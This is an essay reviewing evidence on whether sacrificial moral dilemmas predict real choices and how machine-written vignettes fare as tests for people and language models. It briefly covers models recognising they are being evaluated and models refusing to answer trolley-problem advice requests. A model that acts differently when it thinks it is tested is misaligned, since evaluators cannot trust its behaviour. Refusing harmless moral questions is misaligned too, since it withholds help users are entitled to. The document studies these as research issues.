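Virtual reality seems to let researchers study life-and-death choices without harming anyone. Dickinson cites an early example, a 2012 experiment by Navarrete, McDonald and colleagues on emotion and action in a simulated three-dimensional trolley problem. Participants in such a simulation can see the trolley approach and have to act with their hands before it arrives, instead of ticking a box.

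Virtual reality may improve psychological realism, but the participant knows that the people on the tracks are computer graphics and that nobody will be hurt, whatever she chooses. She may find killing easier than on paper if the headset reminds her of a video game. When answers on paper predict what people do in a simulation, we learn only that one kind of hypothetical choice predicts another.

Simulations could still help to explain a level shift. Researchers could randomly assign people to face the same dilemma as text, in virtual reality or with real victims. If the simulated and real choices matched each other but differed from the answers to the text, the shift would probably come from vividness, time pressure or having to act. If the simulated choices matched the answers to the text instead, real consequences would be the better explanation. The mouse experiment changed all of these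 at once, so it can't separate their effects.

### The results side by side

The table includes the mouse experiment for comparison. "Not tested" means that different people answered on paper and made the real choice.

| Study | What was at stake | Participants | Level on paper and for real | Rank-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostyn and colleagues, mice | Painful shock to one mouse or five (never delivered) | 192 real, 83 on paper | 66% would press the button; 84% did | Odds ratio 1.35 per point, not significant |
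| *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* | Real shock to one person or two | 794 | Not comparable, as the paper dilemmas involved other harms | Positive; "moderate" in the abstract, "very modest" in Bostyn's essay |
| Dickinson | $1 bonuses of other participants | 301 | Not comparable, as the paper dilemmas involved deaths | 13 points in all unequal scenarios; 7 points, not significant in a two-tailed test, in sacrificial ones |
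| FeldmanHall and colleagues | Own money against shocks to another person | 20 real, 26 on paper | Kept £1.53 of £20 on paper and £12.52 for real | Not tested |
| Gold and colleagues, meals | One child's meal or five | 169 real, 100 on paper | Fewer intervened for real | Not tested, but British participants intervened more than Chinese ones in both |
| Gold and colleagues, quiz | £10 prize of one contestant or five | 58 with the button, 108 observers | 57% of observers with a view said "should press"; 78% of those with the button did | Not tested |

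### What may explain the differences

The shifts in level between hypothetical and real choices differ in direction across studies. People made the utilitarian choice more often than expected with mice and quiz prizes, and less often with meals. In the study of money and shocks, they were far more selfish than they had imagined. A forecaster therefore can't apply one general correction, such as assuming people will always be more utilitarian in practice.

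Some of this variation arises because researchers asked different questions. Participants in the mouse and meal studies said what they would do, while observers in the quiz study said what someone else should do. The quiz study therefore found a gap between judgment and action, but didn't test how well people predict their own conduct.

The kind of harm matters too, especially when the person choosing has something to gain. The standard trolley problems don't test how much money a person would accept to let someone suffer. Someone's answers to them could perfectly predict how she trades one stranger's welfare against that of five others without predicting what she does when she can keep £20 by letting someone suffer. FeldmanHall and colleagues' result is good evidence against taking people at their word about self-interest, but much weaker evidence about sacrificial dilemmas.

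The evidence is mixed on whether people choose differently when they can see their victims. Participants in the shock experiments looked at the people they might hurt, and distance had no significant effect on their choices. FeldmanHall and colleagues' participants had met the other person and saw a hand react to each shock, yet kept most of the money. These studies did not compare visible victims with unseen ones, however, so seeing the victim may still matter.

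The biggest obstacle to rank-order prediction may be that researchers usually observe only one real choice per person. This can lower the observed correlation, which by a standard formula is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of its variation that reflects stable differences between people.

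A fairly strong relationship between moral outlook on paper and in practice can look weak when a study measures only one real choice, because a single button press depends so much on mood and chance. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, the set of paper dilemmas has a reliability of 0.8, and the single real choice has a reliability of only 0.2. The observed correlation would be the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.2.

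Researchers can't use the second round of the shock experiments to measure how reliable a single choice is. Participants who switched were often responding to what had just happened, so their inconsistency was partly deliberate. To measure reliability, researchers would need several real choices from each person, with new victims each time so that participants have no earlier shocks to even out. Dickinson collected many choices per person, but most participants gave the same pattern of answers, so there were few differences between them for a questionnaire to predict.

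This correction for unreliability is useful to a psychologist who wants to know whether dilemmas measure something that also guides behavior. But someone forecasting a single decision by one person has to use the observed correlation of 0.2, whatever the reason it is so low.

### How far "predicts poorly" still holds

Answers to sacrificial dilemmas are probably related to real behaviour. The shock experiments found a link, and they had far more participants than the mouse experiment and victims much more like those in the dilemmas. Dickinson's results also suggest a link, although the results on true sacrifices are uncertain.

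The mouse experiment is consistent with a small positive link, since its interval for the real choice, converted to a correlation, runs from about −0.10 to 0.26. The newer studies make it more likely that the original experiment found no link because its data were limited.

The phrase "predicts poorly" still seems right as a warning against forecasting individual choices. If the link in the shock experiments is close to the size the researchers' wording suggests, many people who give strongly deontological answers will redirect the shock, and some who give strongly utilitarian answers will not. Someone choosing a hospital administrator would learn a little about how she might ration treatment from her answers to trolley problems, but much more from her record.

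The claim also holds for levels, where even the direction of the error has varied between studies. Predictions about groups and situations have a mixed record. The difference between British and Chinese participants appeared in both hypothetical and real choices, but differences in moral judgment between kinds of trolley problem did not carry over to decisions about small sums of money. Nobody has tested these predictions where the real harm was severe, so the evidence is weakest for the life-and-death choices that the dilemmas describe.

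## When an unrealistic dilemma is still a useful test

In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook argued in *American Psychologist* that a study need not resemble the situations it is supposed to explain, although critics of sacrificial dilemmas tend to assume that it should. He argued that many experimenters never intend to generalise from the laboratory to the world. They use a theory to predict what people will do in the laboratory, then check whether people do it.

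### Wet roads and wet leaves

Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, illustrates the argument with a wet motorway. Someone who finds the road wet supposes that it has rained. If it has, the leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree beside the road should be wet too, so she climbs up to look. The leaves can test her theory even though they look nothing like a motorway. If they are dry, the theory is refuted, and if they are wet, it has survived a test it could have failed, though it hasn't been proved.

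Chow adds that resemblance can make a test worse. Suppose the rival theory to rain is that someone washed the motorway. The streets of a nearby town resemble a motorway much more than leaves do, but wet streets would fit both theories, because someone could have washed them too. Wet leaves in the treetops are better evidence of rain, because a cleaning crew is unlikely to have reached them.

In everyday violence, an attacker usually both intends the harm and uses his own muscles to inflict it, so ordinary cases can't show whether people object to the intention or the muscular force. Greene, Cushman and colleagues separated the two with a version of the footbridge case in which the workman is dropped through a trapdoor instead of pushed.

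Mook also argued that an artificial study can show that something is possible even if it seldom happens. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to* (2023) gives Milgram's obedience experiments as an example. People are rarely told to shock strangers in daily life, but Milgram wanted to know whether fairly mild social pressure could make them do it, and he found that it could.

Mook argued that artificial conditions can strengthen a result if they make an effect less likely and it appears anyway. The footbridge case meets this condition only in part. Readers are reluctant to push the man even though they know that no one will die, and any amusement at the story should make them less reluctant. But readers who doubt that his body would stop the trolley have an extra reason not to push, so the far-fetched story may itself cause some of the reluctance.

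### Processes within one person

Plunkett and Greene reanalysed the data from the mouse experiment in their commentary, but their broader argument was that critics misunderstand what trolley problems do best. The interesting result is that the same person approves of the switch but rejects the push, and is often puzzled by her own answers.

Plunkett and Greene explain the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases with the dual-process theory that grew out of the 2001 brain-imaging study. In both cases, people do some simple cost–benefit reasoning, which favours acting. In the footbridge case, the harmful act also sets off a stronger emotional response, which usually outweighs that reasoning. If that is right, people with weak emotional responses should approve of the push more often. Plunkett and Greene cite studies that found this, including studies of people with psychopathy, frontotemporal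 dementia or damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion and decision-making. These results support the theory even if the participants had never faced anything like a runaway trolley.

Plunkett and Greene compare the critics to someone who complains that the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't predict how sharp people's eyesight is. In this illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal. Because nearly everyone sees it, researchers can't use it to rank people's eyesight, but they can still learn about vision from it.

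Dilemmas can help psychologists find processes that people share even if the answers predict individual conduct poorly. Suppose that all 100 participants in a study approve of the switch and reject the push. They all have the same score, so the scores can't predict how participants will differ in their later behavior. But the difference between the two cases is as large as it could be, and psychologists would still need to explain it.

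Plunkett and Greene claim an indirect link between answers to dilemmas and conduct. People with psychopathy and some of the patients behave badly in real life and also answer the dilemmas as the theory predicts. This is some evidence that the dilemmas engage a process that matters outside the laboratory. But the evidence comes from people with marked impairments, so it is of little help in ranking healthy people by their answers.

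The theory has changed since 2001. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway and Kahane debate what the dilemmas measure. Conway, a psychologist, supports much of the theory but regards its "hard" version as debunked. That version relied on response times and treated the emotional reaction as the quick, intuitive one. He defends a softer version in which aversion to harm and thought about outcomes operate largely in parallel, perhaps alongside dozens of other processes. The revision counts in favour of the method, because much of the evidence that forced it came from artificial dilemmas, which shows that they can produce evidence against a theory their users favour.

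### Judging choices that one will never face

Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang defend the dilemmas on different grounds. Few people will ever have to decide who dies, but everyone judges the people who do. They call us "moral backseat drivers" and point out that we share the planet with more than seven billion other decision makers. Our judgments of others affect whom we vote for and befriend. One of their examples is the dislike of health economists, who have to put a price on human lives and may therefore seem to lack empathy.

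For a researcher who studies such opinions, the written answer is itself the behaviour being studied. The setting is also less artificial than it looks, since people often form a view of a stranger from a few sentences about his decision, as when they read the news.

The same commentary gives a reason to doubt the 2014 critics' suspicion that answers to trolley problems have no social consequences. It cites studies in which people judged others' trustworthiness by their answers to hypothetical dilemmas, and gave much weight to whether those answers matched their own. A student may be curious about a classmate who would push the man, as the critics observed, but may also be less willing to lend her money.

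None of this helps predict what a doctor will do when the oxygen runs out. Białek and colleagues accept that hypothetical dilemmas are a poor tool for such predictions, but they deny that prediction is the only worthwhile use for them.

### Fruit flies and bones

Bauman and colleagues had already answered the general argument for artificial studies. They agree that scientists learn from simplified models, but only if the model shares the mechanism being studied. Geneticists can study fruit flies because DNA works in basically the same way in flies and people. A fly would be a poor model for human bones because it has an exoskeleton. They add that Mook himself required psychological realism. In Chow's example, the leaf need not look like a road, but the tree has to stand outdoors, because dry leaves in a greenhouse would be no evidence about rain.

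This reply is sound, but it doesn't rule out all sacrificial dilemmas. The same fly can be a good model for one purpose and a bad one for another, so researchers have to judge the dilemmas separately for each mechanism they want to study. The studies of patients suggest that dilemmas trigger an emotional reaction to harming people. But the dilemmas leave out other influences on real choices, such as the wish to share out harm over time and the chance of personal gain.

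A shared mechanism may still matter little in daily life. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to* describes a 2009 study in which people judged food additives with hard-to-pronounce names to be more harmful than those with easy names. In 2017, Bahník and Vranka found the same result with the original ten names, but the effect disappeared when they used 50 new names generated by a standard procedure. The article compares social psychology to drug research that stops at promising molecules, more than 99 per cent of which turn out to be useless. It defends studies of what can happen, but argues that most theories in social psychology also need evidence of what does happen.

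The difference between the switch and footbridge cases has held up better than the additives. A similar gap appeared in Kneer and Hannikainen's oxygen dilemmas, though researchers have not found it in real choices about small sums of money. The difference is well established for moral judgment but, so far, much less so for conduct.

### The same answer from opposite motives

In 2011, Bartels and Pizarro reported that people with more antisocial personality traits, such as psychopathy, were more willing to accept harming some people to save others. Unusually deep concern for everyone's welfare probably doesn't explain their answers.

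Kahane and colleagues argued in 2015 that these answers don't reflect impartial concern for the greater good. Utilitarians typically hold that we should also make great sacrifices ourselves, such as giving most of our income to charities that help distant strangers. Someone's willingness to push a man off a bridge is little or no evidence of whether she would do that, as Conway and Kahane agree.

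The utilitarian label fits philosophers better. Among 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, those who called themselves consequentialists accepted sacrificial harm more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists did. Conway warns that this doesn't show that everyone who accepts such harm is a utilitarian.

He attributes the finding about psychopathy to the way researchers score the answers. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, concern for outcomes favours causing the harm and aversion to harm opposes it, but the participant can give only one answer. Process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski introduced in 2013, adds dilemmas in which causing the harm does not lead to the better result, so both concerns favour refusing.

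The method estimates two quantities. *U* is the probability that concern for outcomes settles the answer. *D* is the probability that aversion to harm settles it when concern for outcomes does not. If neither does, the model assumes that the person accepts the harm. She therefore rejects it with probability:

- (1 − U) × D when the harm leads to the better result
- U + (1 − U) × D when it does not.

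Subtracting the first rate from the second gives U, and dividing the first by 1 − U gives D. Here are two invented participants:

| | Rejects harm with the better result | Rejects harm without it | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Anna and Ben both accept the harm in 60 per cent of ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, so a conventional study would rate them as equally utilitarian. The extra dilemmas show that Anna is torn between two strong concerns, while Ben isn't much troubled by either.

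Conway says that people with antisocial traits resemble Ben. They score lower on both quantities, especially aversion to harm. People who care a great deal about being moral tend to score higher on both. The two tendencies push their answers to ordinary dilemmas in opposite directions, so most of these links do not appear in the conventional score. This may be one reason such scores predict conduct so weakly, since Anna and Ben would probably behave very differently in a hospital.

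The estimates assume that participants agree with the researchers about which result is better, and that aversion to harm affects an answer only when concern for outcomes hasn't already determined it. A later method, the CNI model, also separates out a general reluctance to act.

Kahane grants that psychologists can learn about mental processes in this way, but doubts that they have learned much about moral thinking. People who accept the harm after careful thought can't have needed the effort to work out that five is more than one. If they needed it to override a strong intuition, someone might need just as much effort to walk away from a train wreck despite her urge to help. Kahane also mentions an analysis of 100,000 moral dilemmas that people had posted on an internet forum, few of which were even remotely like a trolley problem.

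Conway answers that real sacrificial choices are everywhere, and his examples include judges who sentence dangerous offenders and professors who fail students. These two stretch the idea too far. A professor who fails a student is applying a standard the student did not meet, while the stranger on the footbridge has done nothing to cause the harm he would suffer. Conway's example of a hospital administrator in the Covid pandemic is much closer, but it is also a reason to write dilemmas about hospitals.

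### Survey answers checked against Swiss votes

One study checked written choices against thousands of real decisions. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these results with a survey of 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities.

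The survey described invented applicants by seven attributes, including sex, age, country of origin and education, which the researchers varied at random. Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five formats. Some read a paragraph about each applicant (a vignette), and others saw the same facts in a table (a conjoint design). Respondents judged applicants either one at a time or in pairs. In the fifth format, they had to choose one applicant from each pair.

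In the real votes, origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be turned down than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table shows how far the survey's estimates of 21 such effects were from those based on the votes.

| Format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
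|---|---|---|---|
| Table, pairs | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Paragraph, pairs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Table, one at a time | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Paragraph, one at a time | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | not applicable |
| Table, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | not applicable |

The paired table reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. Single paragraphs looked most like the real leaflets, but in that format none of the differences by origin was statistically significant. A researcher who relied on single paragraphs would have missed the main reason voters rejected applicants.

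Hainmueller and colleagues think that pairs made respondents pay more attention. They note that respondents shown pairs spent about 60 per cent longer on the tasks and were less likely to accept everyone. But these respondents also judged twice as many applicants, so they spent less time on each, and they would be less likely to accept everyone even if they paid no more attention. For example, someone who rejects 3 per cent of applicants at random has a 74 per cent chance of accepting ten in a row, but only a 54 per cent chance of accepting twenty. Attention may still be part of the explanation, though seeing two applicants together could also make their origins stand out.

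The worst match came from students and staff at a university in Zurich. They may have reported their own views accurately, but those views predicted the municipalities' votes poorly. Many trolley studies also use students, whose answers might be just as poor at predicting what doctors or managers think.

Even the best format underestimated the rejection rate, implying that voters would turn down 21 per cent of the actual applicants when they had turned down 37 per cent. The ballots were secret, so the study also could not test whether individuals voted as they answered. It did validate the effect of changing one detail of a description, which is the kind of result that Plunkett and Greene want from trolley problems.

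The Swiss votes were an unusually favourable case because the real decision also consisted of reading a short description of a stranger and marking an answer in private, and the consequences fell on someone else. The study shows that written choices can reveal what drives real ones, even on a subject where people have reason to hide their prejudices. It doesn't show the same for vignettes about acts that feel very different from filling in a form, such as pushing a man off a bridge.

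### What each claim requires

Researchers can use a pair of bizarre stories to show that respondents see a distinction, as long as the stories are about equally believable. To support a claim about what someone would do, they need to reproduce much more of the real choice, including any fear, pressure or self-interest it involves.

For language models, a vignette has psychological realism if it triggers the same processing as the real input would. The counterpart of experimental realism is that the model doesn't recognize that it is being evaluated.

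| Claim | What it needs from people | What it needs from models |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a moral distinction | *Experimental realism*, so that they read both stories with care. *Psychological realism* only if the researcher also names the process behind the distinction. No *mundane realism*. | No *mundane realism*. Evaluation awareness does little harm if it affects both versions equally. *Psychological realism* only for claims about how the model draws the distinction. |
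| Judges an option to be right | *Experimental realism*, and *psychological realism* for judging, though not for acting. *Mundane realism* if the claim covers everyday cases. | The same judgment whether or not the model recognises a test. *Mundane realism* if the claim covers the moral questions that users ask. |
| Would take the option | *Experimental realism*, and *psychological realism* for acting. *Mundane realism* helps but can't replace a comparison with real choices. | *Mundane realism*, including the means to act, *psychological realism* and no evaluation awareness, plus a comparison with recorded actions. |

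## Which criticisms apply to vignettes written by language models

Researchers can now ask a language model for a thousand stories about offices, schools and family dinners. These stories seem to address the criticism that trolley problems are too strange, but their ordinary settings may do nothing about the critics' other complaints.

### How models write vignettes

One method is to have the model fill in a template. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) started from a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which, where an action leads to both a harm and a benefit. They varied whether the harm is a means to the benefit or a side effect, whether the harm would happen anyway, and whether the main character acts or fails to stop someone else. GPT-4 supplied the details, which the researchers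 combined into eight versions of each scenario. The resulting benchmark, OffTheRails, has 50 scenarios, for a total of 400 items.

In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, but the work will temporarily deprive residents of a place they love. In some versions, residents would lose access anyway because the city has ordered construction there. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect when it wrote both versions at once, so the researchers requested each one separately and supervised that stage themselves.

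Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) gave the model more freedom in *DailyDilemmas*. They asked GPT-4 to turn short descriptions of everyday actions, such as eating a food you dislike, into conflicts that each end in a choice between two actions. In the dilemma about food, you are a dinner guest, your friend has worked hard on a dish you dislike, and you must decide whether to force yourself to eat it. The researchers generated over 50,000 dilemmas and kept 1,360, with 80 on each of 17 topics.

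In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) planned in advance which moral concerns and social settings their vignettes would cover. They were testing moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. They crossed 50 combinations of moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, with four social settings, which made 200 cells. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the themes and GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 vignettes. The researchers scored the wording against a dictionary of moral vocabulary, rejected 318 vignettes and selected 1,000 of the rest, five for almost every cell.

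Selection within each cell favoured the vignettes that scored highest for the intended moral concern. This produced clear examples, but it probably also made stories with an obvious moral point more likely to be chosen.

Researchers have reused the 2024 sets for purposes their creators did not plan, so any flaws in the stories can affect later results. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) used the everyday dilemmas to compare the values behind models' short answers with those in their longer ones. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 adapted dilemmas by which option would benefit the person described.

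### Whether people find the stories realistic

Researchers have seldom asked people how realistic machine-written moral vignettes are. Chiu and colleagues compared their set of 1,360 dilemmas with 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. For each post, a program found the three most similar dilemmas. The researchers then judged these 90 matches themselves and called half similar. So some of the dilemmas resemble conflicts people post about, but this check can't show how many.

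*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares vignettes written by GPT-5 mini more directly with the psychologists' originals. To check the validity of the machine-written vignettes, the researchers asked 39 people, mainly doctoral students in computer science and psychology, to rate a mixture of both. The machine-written vignettes averaged 3.31 and the originals 3.45, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The researchers had decided beforehand that a gap this small would be negligible. The result suggests that a model can imitate an existing set of vignettes well, but it is little evidence of whether either set resembles real life.

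Some researchers treat realism as a condition for keeping a story:

- For *D2VBench* (2026), two annotators accepted or rejected each dilemma according to whether its conflict of values was clear and close to daily life.
- For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, two annotators rated 160 machine-expanded scenarios for realism, among other things, on a five-point scale. They agreed on whether a scenario passed in 92 per cent of cases. This measures how consistent the annotators were, and two people can agree that a scenario is bad.
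- The prompt in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) includes a "realism check", which instructs the model to write something a person might post on Reddit or send to a friend.
- For *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o scored how well each generated dilemma followed the rules for writing it. The author checked a tenth of the dilemmas and agreed with the model over 92 per cent of the time.

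None of these checks produced a score comparable to the realism ratings of the footbridge case. A dinner guest's dilemma is surely more realistic than a falling stranger who stops a trolley, but that is a judgment from reading the stories. Prompting for the style of a Reddit post may also improve only the wording, so a story can sound natural and still contain promises about the future that no one could make.

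### The footbridge case as a layoff decision

A fuller version of the invented story about the manager and the clerk shows how much of a sacrificial dilemma can survive a change of setting:

> Dana manages a small repair firm. Its largest customer blames Lena, one of the mechanics, for a late delivery that was not her fault. Unless Dana dismisses Lena, the customer will leave and five other mechanics will lose their jobs. If Dana dismisses her, the customer will stay and the five will keep their jobs. Dana has no other way to save those jobs. Should Dana dismiss Lena?

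| | Footbridge case | Layoff case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A runaway trolley and a bridge | A small firm and an angry customer |
| Harm | Death | Loss of a job |
| Trade | One person for five | One person for five |
| How the harm helps | The stranger's body stops the trolley | Lena's dismissal satisfies the customer |
| Certainty | The five will die unless someone pushes him, and the push will work | The five will lose their jobs unless Dana dismisses Lena, and the dismissal will work |
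| Options | Push or do nothing | Dismiss Lena or do nothing |

Only the first two rows differ in substance. Most readers have had a job, and many have met an unreasonable customer, so the layoff case has much more mundane realism. But readers still choose between two options with guaranteed results, while a real manager could not be certain of the result of either.

A reader with experience of business may find this certainty especially hard to accept. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the customer would really leave, and that if so, dismissing Lena would have a 40 per cent chance of changing his mind. The expected loss from refusing would be 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 jobs. Dismissing Lena would lose an expected 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 jobs plus Lena's own, or 2.2 in total. A reader who wants only to save jobs would therefore refuse, as a reader with similar doubts might in the footbridge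 case.

She can also think of other things Dana could try, such as showing the customer the delivery records, giving his work to another mechanic or offering him a discount. People who have worked in an office have more ideas about how to calm a customer than about how to stop a trolley.

The new setting also adds moral considerations. Dana has duties to Lena as her employer, and dismissing her on a false charge may be illegal. A reader who refuses may be thinking of employment law, which is irrelevant to the footbridge case. Since the harm is a lost job, the reader's answer is also poor evidence of how they would judge a killing.

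Realism ratings did not predict moral responses in the hospital dilemmas of Carron and colleagues, so the familiar version does not necessarily produce better answers.

### Verdicts on each criticism

The table shows whether each criticism of sacrificial dilemmas also applies to machine-written vignettes about everyday life. It also includes researchers' criticism that vignettes given to models make their moral features explicit. "Data" means a study bears directly on the verdict, and "argument" means the verdict is an inference.

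| Criticism | When people answer | When models answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | Mostly avoided (argument) | Effect of jokes unknown, though emotional text can shift judgments (data) |
| Familiarity | Avoided while the stories are new (argument) | Applies to published stories (data); avoided while the stories are new (argument) |
| Implausible premises | Strange events go, but doubtful certainties stay (argument) | Unclear (argument) |
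| Only two options | Applies (data) | Applies (data) |
| Narrow choice of situations | Applies in a new form (data on the stories' content) | Applies in a new form (data on the stories' content) |
| Moral features pointed out | Little sign of a problem (weak data) | Applied to some older models (weak data); unclear for newer ones |
| Absent stakes | Applies (data from human-written dilemmas) | Applies (argument) |

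### Humour

Everyday stories lack the features that probably make the footbridge case funny, such as using a large man's body to stop a trolley. The dinner guest's problem may bore readers, which would also lower experimental realism, but it doesn't make a death seem funny. No one in these studies asked readers whether the stories amused them, so this conclusion rests on the stories' content.

Nobody has shown that models have a reaction like amusement when they answer. In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), models chose whether to pull a lever in 27 "Absurd Trolley Problems". To find out how absurdity affects the answers, researchers would need a serious version of each problem with the same trade-off.

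There is better evidence about mood in the surrounding text. Zhu and Lazar (2026) report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that Shaw and colleagues found unrelated emotional passages could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent. Kilov and colleagues put 30 of these passages before their own vignettes, one at a time. This often changed how many moral features the models listed, but the content of the features stayed much the same. The two studies measured different things, and a model may notice the same facts but reach a different verdict. An amusing passage might therefore change a model's answer, as comedy changes people's, whether or not the model finds anything funny.

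### Familiarity

This criticism applies much less to machine-written vignettes when the respondents are human, because a person can't recognise a story that a model has just written. She may recognise the type after reading twenty of them, but she has no rehearsed answer to the dilemma about Lena.

Language models have been trained on far more text about trolley problems than any psychology student has read. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) compared prompts that only named a dilemma with prompts that described it. Asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes 14 per cent of the time when the prompt named the trolley problem and every time when it described the scene. With the same change, o3-mini's approval of the push in the footbridge case rose from 2 to 71 per cent.

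Much of this apparent effect of familiarity comes from refusals. When the prompt named the problem, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69 per cent of the time, and o3-mini refused to answer about the footbridge 86 per cent of the time. But GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever 99 per cent of the time when asked whether this is "morally permissible", although that prompt also named the problem. Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice triggered safety refusals. He also found that GPT-4o's approval under an identical prompt fell from 30 to 14 per cent within nine days, perhaps because OpenAI had changed its safety filters. A famous name can therefore change the answer, but its effect depends on other parts of the prompt.

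Researchers who test models only on published scenarios can overestimate how well the models match people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of moral scenarios from earlier research, and of reworded versions with a different meaning. The models' ratings agreed closely with people's on the originals but considerably less on the reworded versions. The models may have learned the published ratings, or they may have responded too weakly to small changes in wording.

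A new vignette avoids this problem until someone publishes it. The 2024 sets are already public, so later models may have trained on them. A laboratory can generate new vignettes for each test, but these may resemble one another.

### Implausible premises

The Noor story suggests that readers doubt ordinary premises too. Fränken and colleagues asked 100 people to judge ten of their scenarios. As in earlier research, people found an action less permissible when the harm was a means and when the harm would not have happened otherwise, but the effects were weak. The researchers had also expected people to judge acting more harshly than failing to prevent someone else's action, but the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

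They suggest that readers may not have accepted the story. Readers may have assumed that if Noor declined to renovate the park, someone else would probably do it, regardless of what the text said. In a standard trolley problem, only one person is in a position to act. If this explanation is right, the ordinary setting weakened the experiment, because readers know how such projects work and can fill in what the story leaves out.

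They did not test this explanation, and there are others. The experiment used only mild harms, because severe ones can overwhelm other effects, and people may not care much who causes a temporary inconvenience in a park. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants how likely the harm would be if Noor did nothing. The same question would be useful for any generated vignette that describes an outcome as certain.

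It is harder to tell whether models answer on the basis of the facts stated in a vignette. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked models and people what further information might matter to a moral judgment. For 12 published vignettes, human assessors preferred the suggestions of four of the six models to those of people without training in philosophy. These models could list facts a story leaves out, but that doesn't show whether they also replace stated facts with different assumptions without saying so. To detect that, researchers would have to ask models for their own probabilities.

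### Two options and nothing else

Most of these vignettes end in a choice between two actions, as trolley problems do. The templates and prompts require this format, so using them to generate more vignettes does not remove this limitation.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested what happens when respondents have more options. About half of their 307 dilemmas came from film plots, which GPT-5 rewrote as conflicts between two options. In the others, taken from the collection in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), an AI system has to choose.

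Choi and colleagues then added a compromise and a reframed alternative to each dilemma. The compromise preserves an important aim from each side, while the reframed alternative changes the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the original options ignored. In the layoff case, a compromise might be to move Lena to other customers' work for six months. A reframed alternative might be to ask all six mechanics how they would want to share the loss if the customer left.

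Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma. The researchers took the most common human choice as the human answer. The table shows how often respondents chose one of the two added alternatives. People wrote these alternatives for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

| Respondent | Alternatives written by people | Alternatives written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
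| 15 models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

In about six dilemmas out of ten, the human answer was one that a two-option vignette would not have offered. This slightly overstates people's enthusiasm for such answers, since two of the four options were of this kind and random choices would have produced 50 per cent. Compromises were more popular than reframed alternatives. Respondents rarely chose either in the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, which most resemble sacrificial dilemmas.

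Research with human respondents supports the same conclusion. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Guzmán and colleagues in which 71 per cent of 1,745 participants chose a compromise at least once in dilemmas about war. They also cite Di Nucci's finding that people became much less willing to divert the trolley when they could have sacrificed themselves instead. So a third option can change how people see the original two, even if they don't choose it.

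The models' figures depend heavily on who wrote the alternatives. The 41-point difference may partly reflect differences between the dilemmas, since each had alternatives from only one source. The dilemmas alone are unlikely to explain it, because people who read the same ones chose the alternatives about equally often whoever had written them. One possible reason is that models prefer text written by another model, and wider problems arise when the writer and the respondent are both language models. The models' choices also change when they have more than two options.

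Respondents can choose an alternative in a vignette without having to carry it out, though. When Choi and colleagues compared alternatives written by models and by people, judges generally preferred the models' versions, but these tended to be less practical. In practice, Dana might find that Lena's transfer satisfies nobody. A four-option vignette is therefore closer to a manager's real situation, but it still leaves out the work of finding a solution and making it succeed.

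A researcher who only wants to know whether respondents see a moral distinction can still rule out every way of avoiding the dilemma. But if she wants to predict what Dana would do, this may well exclude the option Dana would choose first.

### A narrow choice of situations

Trolley studies use a few dramatic stories about death. Machine-written sets cover far more topics, but the model's tendencies influence which conflicts appear. Chiu and colleagues sorted the values in their dilemmas under several theories. Among the virtues on Aristotle's list, truthfulness accounted for more than half. Fairness was the most common of the moral foundations, at 35 per cent, while purity was rare. The dilemmas also had more to do with self-expression than with religion, family and authority. Chiu and colleagues attribute these imbalances to GPT-4.

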